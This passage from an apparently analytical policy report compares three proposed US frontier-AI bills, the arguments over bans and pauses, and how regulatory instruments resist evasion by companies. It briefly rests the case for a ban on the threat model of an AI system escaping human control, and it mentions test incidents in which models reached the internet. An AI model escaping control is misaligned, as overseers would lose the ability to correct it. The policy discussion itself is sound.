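| What the government could stop | Development, internal use or release of a model that poses an imminent catastrophic risk (July version) | Release of an advanced model that lacks approval | Release of a model that seems unacceptably dangerous, and growth in abilities beyond set limits |
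| When it could act | In an emergency, with orders lasting 45 or 90 days (July version) | Before release | Emergency orders almost at once, most other measures after 18 months |

Under the July version of the FRONTIER Act, the Secretary of Commerce could issue a provisional emergency order lasting up to 45 days on a preliminary finding. A final order would need a written finding and could last up to 90 days, and the secretary could renew it only after a new finding. Each order would have to state what the company must do to get it lifted. The company could ask for a rapid hearing, at which the government would have to justify the order, and could then go to court.

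These rules would have addressed several of Anthropic's complaints about the Fable 5 letter, which gave no details of the security concern. The July version would also have made such orders the federal government's only way to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk, ruling out export controls for that purpose.

A company that disobeyed an order could be fined $10 million a day for each violation. Over 90 days, one continuing violation would cost $900 million, far less than the $20 billion gain in the earlier example of a company tempted to break a ban. A large company would therefore probably care more about the threat of prosecution for wilful violations than about the fine.

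Trahan released a summary of a revised version on 19 November, with the full text to follow, according to Targeted News Service. Hashim and colleagues describe this version as the least prescriptive of the three, with no binding federal safety standards.

The MONITOR Act would turn the administration's informal approval of new models into a licensing system. Companies would have a legal process in place of private requests, but the agency's staffing and deadlines would become critical. Schiff introduced the bill on 3 December, so it has had almost no public scrutiny.

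The SAFE AI Act draft goes furthest. Its evaluators would test models both before a company's own staff could use them and before release. CAISI, the government's testing body, could also require developers to maintain meaningful human oversight, and to set and keep to limits on how fast their models' abilities grow or on what goes into building them. Hashim and colleagues conclude that CAISI could in effect ban fully automated AI research, which the British ban bill also targets. A strict regulator could therefore use this law to impose part of a development ban.

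The delay is a serious drawback. If Congress passed the draft in March 2027, most measures would start in September 2028. Open-weight models trail closed ones at hacking by only a few months, so a hacking ability that worried officials when the law passed could be available to anyone long before the evaluators started work.

The SAFE AI Act draft is the only one of the three with a Republican sponsor, Celeste Maloy. In the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), Jacobs calls the proposal "a floor – not a ceiling", and Maloy says it leaves room for Utah and other states to set their own safeguards. The original FRONTIER Act was still in committee in September, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026). None of the three seems likely to become law before this Congress ends in January 2027, so their sponsors will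 probably have to reintroduce them.

### Whether lesser rules are enough

In *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can* (2026), Andrea Miotti, who leads ControlAI, argues that governments should prohibit superintelligence now and not wait for another "warning shot". MIRI also wants a halt. Their case is strongest if a single system could escape human control, because fines and lawsuits would come too late, and even testing before release might be too late.

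Supporters of lesser rules can reply that the SAFE AI Act draft would let the government intervene during development, and that ban bills have moved through legislatures no faster. A ban would also need many of the same inspectors, records and tests, so a government that started with regulation would be better prepared to impose one. MIRI's governance team seems to accept some of this. In *The Hawley-Blumenthal AI Risk Evaluation Act*, the team praises a Senate bill under which the Energy Department would evaluate whether AI systems could reach superintelligence. Within 360 days, Congress would receive a plan for permanent oversight, which could include licensing or even nationalisation. The disagreement is largely about how much time is left, and people who think there is very little consider 18 months a long wait.

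Many people who want binding rules do not want a ban. Anthropic wants common testing standards "codified in strong regulation and applied equally across frontier model developers". According to the Office of Rep. Whitesides, more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies, including chief executives, asked the US government in July 2026 to support an international effort to develop ways to deliberately pace automated AI development. Unlike a voluntary promise, a binding rule would let a careful company spend more time on safety without losing customers to a careless one.

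The text of a law matters more than the motives of the companies it regulates. Critics can point to OpenAI's lobbying against SB 1047 and warn that AI companies would shape the rules to suit themselves. Legislators can test a company's sincerity by proposing a rule that would burden it, such as one giving inspectors access to its internal models.

Narayanan and Kapoor would rely mostly on defences where the harm happens, such as email filters, which don't depend on any AI company obeying the law. This is probably the best approach for everyday fraud. It is less convincing for a new disease or a sudden wave of attacks on old hospital computers, because building the defences may take years. Incident reports and outside tests would also help, because defenders need to know what is coming.

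In *Senator Sanders’ Call for an AI Pause Conflates Different Issues*, an article for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londoño (2026) argues that a pause would let attackers catch up with defenders. In Londoño's view, defenders need the strongest models to stay ahead because a well-staffed criminal group can make up for a weaker model with more human labour. Londoño adds that the break-in at Hugging Face revealed a route of attack that companies had not expected, so defenders could learn from it and improve their systems.

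This argument is strong against a pause in one country, since foreign developers could keep improving models that criminals can download. It is weaker against a global pause, because attackers would stop getting better models too. Hugging Face's experience also complicates the argument, because its investigators needed a stronger model less than they needed one that would answer them.

Londoño blames several other incidents on badly designed tests, in which companies connected models to the internet by mistake. Londoño wants better test environments instead of a pause. But human error is a good reason for inspection. An outside auditor could check the connection before the test began, which would cost far less than stopping development.

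### How each instrument handles evasion

Rules on sales are harder to escape by moving abroad than rules on training. A company that moves its data centre from California to another country still has to follow European law if it wants European customers. Governments have much less power over a foreign developer that publishes its model for free and does no business with them.

The table rates each instrument against the four ways of ignoring a rule, assuming a government has enough trained staff to use it. Delay includes lawsuits, lobbying and using loopholes.

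| Instrument | Defiance | Concealment | Relocation | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published plans and incident reports | Officials can easily see a missing plan, but American fines are small | Weak, because the company learns of incidents first | Works while the company wants local customers | Weak, because the company can write a vague plan or revise it |
| Outside testing and inspectors | Strong, because a refusal is obvious | Fairly strong if inspectors can see internal models and chip records | Weak, unless sales or chip purchases depend on access | Moderate, because the company can dispute what inspectors may see |
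| Approval before release | Strong for hosted services, but too late once weights are public | Weak against secret internal use | Works for paid services, but not for foreign open-weight models | Strong if the model has to wait, weak if a missed deadline counts as approval |
| Liability | Moderate, because the company may treat damages as a cost of business | Weak, unless victims can get the company's records | Weak if the company has no local property | Weak, because lawsuits and appeals can take years |
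| Whistleblower protection | Adds little, because the violation is already public | Strong if employees trust the protection | Weak, because foreign employers may be free to retaliate | Weak, though leaked documents can undermine a company's defence in court |
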